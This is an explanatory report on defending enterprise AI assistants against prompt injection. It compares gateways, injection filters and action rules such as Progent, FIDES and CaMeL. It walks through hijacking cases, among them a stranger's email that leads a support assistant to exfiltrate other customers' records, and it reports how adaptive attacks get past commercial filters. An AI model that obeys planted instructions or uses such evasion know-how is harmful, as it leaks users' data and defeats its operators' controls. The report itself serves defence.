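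An attack is easier to block when it leads an employee back to the open web. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of Zenity's 2025 Black Hat talk, describes an outside email that made Copilot reply with a phishing link when asked to summarise the inbox. An AI gateway would have missed this too, but a web filter could have blocked the page when the employee clicked the link, if it recognised the address as malicious.

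ShadowLeak left the customer even less to inspect. The attack would have bypassed the company's AI gateway, because the agent ran entirely on OpenAI's servers. A proxy monitoring the employee's browser traffic could have recorded a harmless request to go through the day's emails and, later, a report. Neither the request nor the report would have shown the leak, because the agent sent the data out in a separate request. The company's main control was deciding whether to let ChatGPT connect to the mailbox.

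Almost all of the attack on the appliance company's own assistant would have passed through the gateway. Even a model gateway would have received the stranger's email, the tool call for other customers' records, the records themselves on the next call, and the draft reply before the software sent it. It could have stopped the attack at each of these points if a filter had detected the instruction or a rule had forbidden the lookup.

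This visibility depends on the company closing the other routes. A developer who still has the provider's key can call the model directly, and when software calls a tool from its own code, the call never passes through a tool gateway. Coding agents on employees' laptops are another gap. If the malicious file that Forever Security found had led an agent to install its package, a model gateway could have seen the model's command to install it, but the malware's own traffic would have bypassed the gateway.

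So a gateway can inspect an assistant most fully when the company could also redesign it. The appliance company's developers could add a filter at the gateway or limit the lookup function to the sender's own orders. Copilot's customers can do neither, nor can customers of most other products in the published demonstrations, including ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Salesforce Einstein. The demonstrations provide good evidence that hijacking works but little evidence that a customer's gateway would prevent it.

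Vendors of hosted assistants could close part of this gap by offering control points to their customers. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* aims for this, arguing that companies cannot rely on "black-box agents" in other firms' clouds. The customer could then apply its own policy to an assistant it does not run, but would depend on the vendor to provide every control point and report each action faithfully.

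### Official advice

In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C wrote that prompt injection will remain a residual risk and "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance". That covers gateways, though the article doesn't name them. David C accepts that products can reduce the risk, but advises buyers to beware of any that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces that risk.

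David C would put most of the effort into safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do. One suggestion from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is to reduce an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The appliance company would not let a stranger search its customer database, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to search it either. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

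The advice draws on the history of SQL injection. These attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. David C fears the same will happen with AI.

OWASP's advice on prompt injection has become firmer. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* said it was unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition advises companies to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. OWASP also moved "excessive agency", the risk from assistants with too many tools, permissions or freedoms, from sixth place to third in its ranking.

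According to the same edition, prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the record would look the same if attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed, so it doesn't show that gateways or any other defence have kept the number of incidents down.

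OWASP's more detailed guidance does support some use of gateways. It recommends firewalls between an agent and its tools, and limits on how often anyone can query a model. An attacker who needs 10,000 attempts and can make only one a minute would need about a week, which gives defenders time to notice. A query limit would not have slowed EchoLeak, which needed only one email once the researchers had worked out the method.

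The guidance also includes a "Rule of Two" for agents. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. The appliance company's assistant does all three. The company could comply by having an employee approve each reply, but that would use up much of the time the assistant was meant to save.

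OWASP's community includes companies that sell competing products. Its September statement quotes Palo Alto Networks, which contributes to the list and sells a gateway, and Bargury, whose company sells a rival approach. OWASP's advice still doesn't recommend one type of product as the solution. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, called for "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool them.

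NIST traces agent hijacking to the same mixing of instructions and data that David C describes, but it has not yet published a comparable position on gateways. It notes that some defences exist and calls for more tests of how well they withstand new attacks. Federal Register (2026) carried a request for evidence on securing AI agents, due in March, and NIST said the answers might inform technical guidelines.

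NIST is still writing more specific security controls for AI, with separate versions planned for assistants, single agents and groups of agents. By October 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project had released a concept paper and a draft outline for predictive AI, which doesn't cover assistants or agents. The project's name changed that month because an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

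### Soft and hard boundaries

Bargury's distinction between soft and hard boundaries explains why much of this advice favours limits on actions. A soft boundary relies on an AI model to recognise and enforce it. System instructions, safety training and injection filters are all soft. A hard boundary is ordinary software that makes an action impossible whatever the model outputs.

Attackers can get past both kinds of boundary. They bypass a hard boundary through a software bug, which engineers can fix. Zenity Labs argues that there will always be some input that defeats a soft boundary, and that a bypass is "the system working as intended". Soft boundaries work most of the time, but an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Bargury still considers them useful because they are easy to add and can operate where no single company controls the whole environment.

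Perplexity's block on local files in its Comet browser is a hard boundary, and it had a bug of this kind. Zenity found a form of file address that the first patch had missed, and Perplexity blocked it the same day. Comet's soft boundaries had done worse in the original attack, where one run produced a warning only after the files had left the computer. A gateway in audit mode has the same limitation, because it logs data leaving but doesn't stop it.

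Hard boundaries can fail in practice. Bargury's article gave three examples from 2025. ChatGPT checked image addresses before loading them, Salesforce Einstein did not read the output of its own tools, and Copilot did not display images from its answers. Bargury wrote that each would hold until someone found a bypass. In August 2025, Zenity's own AgentFlayer attacks got past ChatGPT's check and hijacked Einstein, though the Einstein attack affected only customers who had enabled an additional action, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*.

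The larger drawback of a hard boundary is that it makes the assistant less useful. Bargury compares it to a surgeon removing a whole organ as a precaution. Vendors face pressure to offer more capable assistants, and Bargury lists restrictions they have since dropped, such as Anthropic's early reluctance to let Claude browse the web. The strongest argument for soft boundaries, which Bargury also presents, is that better models may learn to enforce them strictly. Models' average benchmark scores are rising, but these averages don't measure what a determined attacker can still get through.

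A gateway can contain both soft and hard boundaries. Its injection filter is soft, while a rule that blocks a particular tool call is hard, as long as ordinary software makes the decision. TrueFoundry's product offers both, at different points on the same path. For the appliance company, scoring the stranger's email would be a very different defence from blocking any lookup outside the sender's own orders, even if the same vendor supplied both.

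## Filters under test: fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A gateway's injection filter typically scores each message for signs of an attack, and the gateway blocks or flags those that score above a threshold the company sets. The filter can let an attack through or stop an honest customer, so the appliance company needs at least two figures to judge the filter.

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter catches. If strangers send 200 malicious emails and the filter flags 189, its recall is 94.5%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. If it flags one of 1,000 emails from honest customers, that rate is 0.1%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message tends to raise both figures. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so a vendor's recall figure is of little use without the false-positive rate.

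An employee who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. That likelihood is the filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are attacks. Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the filter.

### Tests on fixed attacks

Most published tests run a filter on one fixed collection of attacks and another of harmless text. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup very close to a gateway this way. Some security teams use a language model to read computer logs and recommend a response. Attackers can get text into those logs, for instance by putting it in a web request. The researchers, three of whom work for Clone Systems, placed a proxy between such an assistant and its model. The proxy ran NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, largely with its default checks.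 It used a language model to check each incoming message for injections, then checked outgoing answers for private data.

The test used 200 attacks disguised as log entries and 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without the proxy, the same model caught 50 of the attacks (25%) and raised no false alarms. With the proxy, it caught 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one ordinary line (0.1%). The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because every message that passes needs three model calls in a row. The system ran on one Apple computer, and better hardware would cut the delay. Even so, the researchers recommend the system only where a person approves each action or the response can wait. When they added a small, fast model to decide which messages needed the full check, the median delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell to 58%.

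The 94.5% may not apply to attacks like the stranger's email to the appliance company. The researchers took 150 of the attacks from public collections of harmful requests that other researchers use to test jailbreaking, and made the other 50 by disguising requests from the same collections. Many of these requests have a subject that a classifier can recognise as harmful, whereas the stranger's email asks for order details, as honest customers do.

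The harmless text was also easy, since server logs seldom contain requests, unlike customer emails, which nearly always do. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. For one event in 1,000, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003% to nearly 0.6%.

Filters can be much faster than this. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a small model that outputs a single token, safe or unsafe. The model's median delay was 14.3 milliseconds, roughly a thousandth of the proxy's, though the two teams used different hardware. It caught 88% of 4,417 English injection attempts and missed about 530. The 15 filters in the comparison caught between 66% and 90% of these attempts, and the one that caught the most took about 72 milliseconds.

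That set contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false positives. Across all the collections in the comparison, HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless items. On ordinary Russian requests the rate was 1.6%, but it rose to 26.2% when the team simulated typing with the wrong keyboard layout. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the harmless text. The researchers tested their own filter, but they are open about its limits. They disclose that at least 27.1% of their Russian injection set overlaps with the training data, which makes the 99.9% recall on that set hard to interpret.

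Recall also depends on the mix of attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the rule-based part of an open-source filter called prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler planted instructions. The EchoLeak email, which got past Microsoft's classifier, used the subtler kind of instruction.

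Munirathinam also tested a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. It scored perfectly on examples generated for the project. In a set of 50 business documents that had played no part in its design, it missed all 30 that contained an attack.

Injections are also hard to detect in web pages, where a planted instruction may be one sentence among thousands of words. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for injections against browser agents on working copies of sites such as a forum and a classified ads page. They then ran nine published detectors on samples of the browser content these agents receive, 817 with an injection and 109 without. The table shows five of the nine.

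| Detector | Injected samples flagged | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 32.2% | 5.5% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 22.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.3% | 0% |
| Protect AI (first version) | 0% | 0% |
| Protect AI (second version) | 89.5% | 98.2% |

The second Protect AI detector flagged clean pages more often than injected ones. It can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers split longer pages into pieces and gave each page the score of its most suspicious piece. This gives a long page many chances to cause a false alarm. If each piece had a 1% chance, a page of 20 pieces would have an 18% chance.

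Syros and colleagues note that every method they tested had near-perfect results in its developers' own evaluation. Their test has weaknesses too, since they made the 817 samples by inserting 79 attack texts into just 31 captured pages, and the Llama Guard models are meant mainly for recognising harmful content. But the search system had refined these attacks only against the agents, not against any detector, so the detectors' poor results are not due to attacks designed to evade them.

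The largest collection of real injections comes from Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 38,675 web pages containing an injection with the same pages without it. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live page that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The pairing prevents a detector from scoring well just because attacked pages cover different subjects from clean ones.

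The researchers asked 16 models to classify the pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best balance of recall and precision, but it wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small filter that the team trained on the paired pages, had a better balance than any of them. It wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40% of the clean pages, depending on the format in which it received them. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general-purpose models.

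Chen and colleagues also found good evidence for having a separate filter. They gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the injected pages and recorded when a model followed the injection. In 74% of those cases, the same model had flagged the page when its only job was to check for attacks. A separate check could therefore catch many of these attacks, even if the gateway used the same model for both jobs.

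### When attacks are rare

Suppose a large company's gateway handles one million requests a day, 100 of them hostile, and its filter matches the figures from the NeMo Guardrails test, a recall of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The filter would catch about 95 of the 100 attacks on an average day. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only about 95 of the roughly 1,095 alarms would be real, a precision of a little under 9%.

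The precision is low because attacks are rare. If 10,000 of the million requests were hostile, the same filter would catch 9,450 of them and raise 990 false alarms, for a precision of about 90%. No one has published a reliable figure for how many hostile messages reach enterprise assistants, so a company cannot calculate its precision in advance. But it can measure its false-positive rate by running the filter in audit mode on a few weeks of real traffic.

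The effect of false alarms depends on what the gateway does with flagged requests. If it blocks them automatically, 1,000 honest requests fail each day, or one in a thousand, which many companies might accept. If employees spend two minutes reviewing each alarm, this takes about 36 hours a day, or between four and five full-time jobs. The reviewers would also see more than ten false alarms for every real one, and after a while they may start approving messages without reading them.

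The results are much worse with a higher false-positive rate. On the pages that Chen and colleagues used for a later experiment, BrowseSafe-Guard caught 94.53% of the original attacks, almost exactly the recall in the example, but flagged 6.93% of the clean pages. At that rate, the company would get about 69,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 730 would be real. If the company blocked every flagged request, it would stop one legitimate request in 14.

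### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures how a filter handles existing attacks. But an attacker whose email fails can reword it and try again, so security researchers also test defences with adaptive attacks, which a person or program revises in response to the defence.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences, three of them detectors, on 100 cases. The team assumed an attacker with full access to the agent and the defence, and used software to optimise the planted text against both. Each defence failed against more than half of the adapted attacks. A trained detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones against one agent and 10% against another.

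Those agents used small models of seven and eight billion parameters, and outsiders seldom have access to the internals of a company's assistant. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can succeed with less access. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the defences were filters. To attack these, a program wrote candidate texts and used the filter's score and verdict on each to write better ones. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, the best of the four.

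People did better than the program. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who had only limited feedback from the systems they attacked. Together, the participants succeeded in every scenario in a selected group, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text.

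Adding more filters did not solve the problem in those tests. Combining detectors worked better in Munirathinam's study, but only against texts that targeted a single detector. An attacker who knew how one prompt-shield detector worked cut its detections from 19 out of 20 to none. A second detector also fell from 100% to zero, but the full set of detectors caught all 20 of the texts that had defeated it. An attacker facing the full set would revise the text until it passed every check, as Nasr and colleagues did against several filters combined.

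Filters can also fail for reasons unrelated to wording. Many filters examine far less text at once than the model they protect, and *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can exploit this difference.

Both 2025 studies examined whether a well-resourced attacker could defeat a defence, and Nasr and colleagues say they did not try to measure how hard that was. A company also needs to know how much a filter slows an attacker down, which Chen and colleagues measured on 1,024 tasks.

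For each task, the researchers set up a browser agent in a sandbox with web pages, tools, messages and invented private data. The first attempt used an unmodified injection from the collection. If the agent did not carry out the attacker's goal, one model studied the agent's actions and another rewrote the injection. The sandbox then reset for the next attempt. This search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts. They ran it against an agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, once without a filter and once with BrowseSafe-Guard checking every page before the agent read it.

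| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Success within 64 attempts, when the goal was to change something | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Average number of attempts | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

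The filter blocked 94.53% of the pages with their original injections, but it lowered the success rate of an attacker with 64 attempts by about nine percentage points. It also stopped the agent from finishing almost 7% of ordinary tasks. The filter was more useful against a less persistent attacker, and it raised the average number of attempts by about three-quarters.

Of the 862 attacks that succeeded with the filter in place, 848 used a page the filter had let through. In the other 14, the filter blocked the page but the attacker still succeeded, for example because the aim was to disrupt the user's task. The user would often have noticed nothing, because the agent also completed the user's own task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks meant to change something, such as a file or a message.

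The choice of model made a larger difference than the filter. Without any filter, attackers trying to change something succeeded on 7.90% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 82.13% against Flash-Lite. Across all attacker goals, the rate for Sonnet 5 was 30.66%. Chen and colleagues did not test Sonnet 5 with the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter would help a more resistant model.

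### Why a small gap becomes a large one

A little arithmetic shows how a filter that stops nearly every attack can still lose to a patient attacker. Call the chance that one attempt gets through *p*. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A filter with a recall of 94.5% has a *p* of 5.5%. The attacker's chance of success passes 50% on the 13th try and reaches about 68% after 20. Raising recall to 99% cuts the chance after 20 tries to about 18%, and the attacker then needs 69 tries for an even chance. Halving the share of attacks a filter misses roughly doubles the number of tries an attacker needs for the same chance of success.

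The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that the model follows every injection that passes the filter, but neither is quite true. Most filters will give the same email the same score each time, so only new wording counts as a new try. Many injections that reach the model also fail. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the unprotected agent followed only 4% of the original injections.

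With a *p* of 5.5%, the formula predicts a success rate of 36% after eight tries and 97% after 64. The measured rates were 60.35% and 84.18%. The attacker did better than predicted early on because each failure helped to improve the next attempt. The success rate later levelled off because no amount of rewriting worked on some tasks. The formula is therefore a poor forecast for a single company, but it is still useful for showing that an attacker who can keep trying has more than a 5.5% chance against a filter that blocks 94.5% of attacks.

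A check with a narrower job may hold up better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive program attacked nine defence configurations more than 20,000 times, trying over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a check in ordinary application code, which examined each answer before the user received it and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

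The researchers had embedded the secrets themselves, so they knew what counted as a leak. The appliance company could use a similar check to keep a known password out of every reply. A customer's address is harder to protect, because the assistant should send it only to that customer.

### How many tries an attacker gets

Defenders can reply that a real attacker does not get 64 attempts and a report on each failure. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares jailbreaking attacks under equal conditions, limits the number of queries because they cost money and a series of suspicious ones may attract attention. It also compares success rates only when the attackers had the same number of attempts.

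That rule prevents most comparisons between the studies here, but results within one study show how much the number of queries matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tested how well leading models resist injections written by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon itself was the most resistant, withstanding 87% of the attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. In a smaller experiment, a different attacker had only 25 queries against Gemini Flash 3.6 and succeeded in six of 80 scenarios.

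Six out of 80 (7.5%) is far below the 60% that Chen and colleagues recorded with a filter in place after eight attempts. The target models, goals and attacking programs all differed, so neither figure is a safe guide to what a few attempts can achieve elsewhere.

A stranger who emails the appliance company would have a harder time than either team's software, because the stranger learns only from the assistant's replies and may learn nothing if the gateway silently drops a message. Each failed attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the attack. Munirathinam's prompt-shield tracks repeated attempts by keeping a running score for each source. In one test, after ten messages that scored just below the threshold, it blocked a later message from the same source that it would normally have allowed.

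This test shows that the mechanism works, but not how many attackers it would catch or how many persistent, frustrated customers it would block. The mechanism also requires the gateway to recognise that the messages come from the same source.

The defenders' reply is weaker when an attacker can practise somewhere else. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who first runs the target agent on their own computer and watches the traffic between the agent and its model. The attacker then needs to post only the finished text on the real site, which an ordinary user account allows. The search for that text took about 15 minutes for one representative attack. As with MemGhost, the victim's gateway would have no record of the practice.

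Practising on a copy helps an attacker less if the copy differs from the original. An outsider may not know which filter the appliance company uses, where it has set the threshold or what its system instructions contain. It is unclear how well attacks carry over between systems. Chen and colleagues found that on 284 of 1,024 tasks, attackers succeeded against all seven agents tested, but the software had written a separate attack for each agent.

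An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can instead try many companies once each. If 20 companies each have a 5.5% chance of missing a differently worded attack, the formula again gives a 68% chance that at least one of them misses it. No company would see more than one attempt, so a limit on repeated queries does much less against this attacker than against one who wants the appliance company's records in particular.

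### Commercial filters tested by outsiders

The vendors' articles on gateways give no figures for the share of attacks stopped, so a buyer has to look to tests by others. In one such test, the consultancy Wavestone used an automated attack tool called Promptfoo on three filters sold by cloud providers, including Google's Model Armor and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. According to Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, each blocked between 95% and 97% of the attack prompts, which used various injection and jailbreaking techniques to obtain harmful content or private information.

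Model Armor therefore appears in both kinds of test. It blocked at least 95% of Wavestone's fixed prompts, but the adaptive program of Nasr and colleagues got past it more than 90% of the time. Both results can be correct. A company that mainly expects people to copy known attacks from the internet could reasonably rely on Wavestone's result, and Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. The adaptive result should be given more weight by a company whose data someone would spend weeks trying to steal. Some of Nasr's team work for Google DeepMind, so their test was not fully independent, but they had no obvious commercial reason to make a Google product look weak.

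Unit 42 compared the guardrails on several platforms and found both kinds of error. The more sensitive filters often flagged harmless prompts, especially requests to review computer code. Some attacks that used role-play or indirect requests got past the input filters, and the output filters did not always catch the harmful answers that followed. Unit 42's parent company sells a competing product, but the false alarms on code are plausible, because code consists largely of commands and a filter built to detect commands may flag it by mistake. The appliance company's developers might have to switch off the filter for their coding assistant, which could be the assistant with the most access.

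These tests cover filters, which are only one part of a gateway. Customers can set the sensitivity of Model Armor and Bedrock Guardrails, so a result at one setting may not apply at another. A gateway may also send only part of the traffic to the filter, or let messages through when the filter is unavailable. Some results do carry over between products, because gateways often use filters from other suppliers, as TrueFoundry's does. None of the outside tests described here evaluated a complete commercial gateway, with a customer's settings and tools, against an attacker who could adapt.

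Test results for commercial filters also go out of date quickly. The supplier can retrain a hosted filter at any time without telling customers, as Microsoft seems to have done after Zenity's attack on Copilot Studio. Google may have improved Model Armor since Nasr and colleagues published their results in October 2025. A retrained filter will probably catch the texts that got past the old one, so testers would have to let the attacker adapt again to find out whether it is more robust.

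## Rules on actions instead of judgments about text

Action rules are designed on the assumption that some planted instruction will get past every filter and that the model will follow it. Ordinary software applies the rules to decide which of the model's tool calls to run. Persistent attackers get past filters by rewording their instructions, but rewording doesn't help against a rule that doesn't use the attacker's text as input. They have to find a harmful action that the rule permits.

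### Why removing one capability can be enough

In June 2025, Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (which can carry the outsider's instructions), and a way to send information out. A company can prevent the theft by removing any one of them, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

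Removing a capability completely can be difficult. Copilot could not send email, but the EchoLeak researchers still got data out through an image address. The trifecta also covers only theft, so it misses a hijacked assistant that deletes files without sending anything out. Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025 and included in OWASP's guidance, covers that case too because it counts the ability to change things alongside the ability to communicate.

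### One ticket and seven rules

Suppose the appliance company's software turns each incoming email into a support ticket. A stranger's ticket complains about a late delivery and also contains a planted instruction, which the model follows completely. The assistant reads the ticket, queries the database for every customer in one city, and tries to email the results to another address the stranger supplied.

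The table shows how seven rules would affect this attack. Two of them use taint tracking, which labels data by its source and restricts the actions that may follow from it.

| Rule | Step it stops | Honest work it also blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Run only listed tools | None, since the assistant needs both tools | Tasks that need an unlisted tool |
| Look up only the verified sender's orders | The query | Helping a customer who writes from a new address |
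| Email only the ticket's sender | The email | Copying in a courier or repair firm |
| Taint tracking: send a record only to people entitled to read it | The email | Sending a delivery date to a neighbour at the customer's request |
| Taint tracking: no consequential action after reading outside text | The email, and the query if the company counts it as consequential | Every automatic reply to a customer |
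| Replace personal data with placeholders | None, but the stranger receives placeholders | Work that needs the real value, such as checking whether an address is in the delivery area |
| Have an employee approve each email | The email, if the employee reads it carefully | Immediate replies, especially at night |

The rule on recipients doesn't stop a stranger who asks the assistant to send the records in an ordinary reply to the ticket, because that email goes to the ticket's sender. The rule on lookups stops both versions of the attack, because the other customers' records never leave the database. It removes the private data from the trifecta but still lets the assistant answer most customers. However, it requires the company to verify the sender's address, which anyone can forge in an unprotected email.

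The ban on consequential actions after reading outside text is the strictest of the seven. Every ticket comes from outside, so the assistant could only draft replies for employees to send, which would end the service in its present form. An assistant that works mainly on internal documents would lose much less.

### Rules written for each task

The support assistant does one job, so its developers can write its rules by hand. An employee's general assistant may get a different request every few minutes. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each request and ordinary software enforces them.

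Before the assistant starts work, the language model reads the user's request and writes rules for the tool calls the task should need. Each rule names a tool and can limit its arguments (the values the assistant fills in), for example by permitting messages only to Alice. The software checks every call against these rules and blocks any call that matches none of them. The assistant then receives an error message and can continue with the user's task.

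Some tasks need more permissions midway. If a user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email, nobody can tell which tools it needs until it has read the list. Progent's language model can therefore propose a new policy after a tool result, but a planted instruction in that result could influence the proposal. A program called an SMT solver, which checks logical statements, compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P permits, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only when

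A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In words, the new policy must not permit any call that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the assistant's model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the share of ordinary tasks completed. Without updates, the first policy cut it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions.

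The 1.0% was measured with the software approving every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. This makes the result more impressive in one way, but it also removes the guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern, that a hostile tool result could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver detects such a change, but someone still has to refuse it.

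Progent also assumes that the user's request is honest. This is reasonable for an employee's assistant but not for the appliance company's, where the request is the stranger's ticket. A model that wrote a policy from that ticket might allow emails to the stranger's second address. The company would need Progent's other kind of policy, a fixed one that staff write in advance and no single-task policy can override.

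### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, presented FIDES, a system from Microsoft that uses taint tracking. It gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, then only Ben and Carl may read a text based on both:

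{Ann, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dora} = {Ben, Carl}

Likewise, one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. Two rules use these labels. A consequential tool call may run only if trusted data led to it, and a message may go only to people who are entitled to read all the data used to write it. The second rule can be too strict. If the appliance company's assistant wrote a list of common dishwasher faults from a hundred customers' records, no customer would be entitled to read it, even if the list named nobody.

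Since nobody can reliably tell which part of the context window influenced an answer, it is safest to assume that all of it did. A single outside email then makes everything the model writes after it untrusted. FIDES avoids much of this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The software stores the emails under a name, and the planning model sees only that name. It asks a second model, which has no tools, to write the summary, and the software stores the summary under another name. The planning model then uses that name to tell the mail tool what to send to the colleague. An instruction planted in one of the emails can spoil the summary but cannot change the recipient.

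Willison proposed this arrangement, called the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL also uses it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published CaMeL in March 2025. The system derives a program from the user's request before reading any untrusted data, then checks each tool call against rules on where the data may go.

Costa and colleagues also tested their system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic assistant whose model reads everything directly, with and without the rules. The table gives the number of successful injections and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

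| Setup | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic assistant, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic assistant with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every attack in both setups, but fewer tasks were completed. On a simple average of the four environments, the completion rate fell from about 84% to 42% for the basic assistant and 50% for FIDES. With the rules switched off, FIDES let 21 injections through, because the planning model could request the hidden text.

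Some of the tasks were lost because GPT-4o has difficulty working with stored items. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel environment from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better. Other tasks are incompatible with the rules because they require the assistant to choose its actions from what it reads. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are of this kind. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker wants an assistant to do.

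The zero in the table also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear. If it marks Jira tickets as internal and forgets that outside emails can create them, a stranger's text will count as trusted.

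CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less, though the figures vary. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) gives CaMeL's published result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists 53.6% for CaMeL with GPT-4o, so the choice of model may explain much of the difference. The same paper reports that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an unprotected assistant, which makes each task more expensive.

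### Placeholders change what the attacker gets

A company can also use the assistant without showing it sensitive data. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) describes a layer that finds sensitive values, such as names and account numbers, and replaces them with placeholders before the text reaches the model. The real values stay in a separate table, and the software puts them back only at an authorised point, such as a payment to a recipient the user named.

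On 200 tasks from another benchmark, about 51% of the protected values were readable in the assistant's context when the software restored them during planning, compared with 1.6% when it restored them only at the authorised point.

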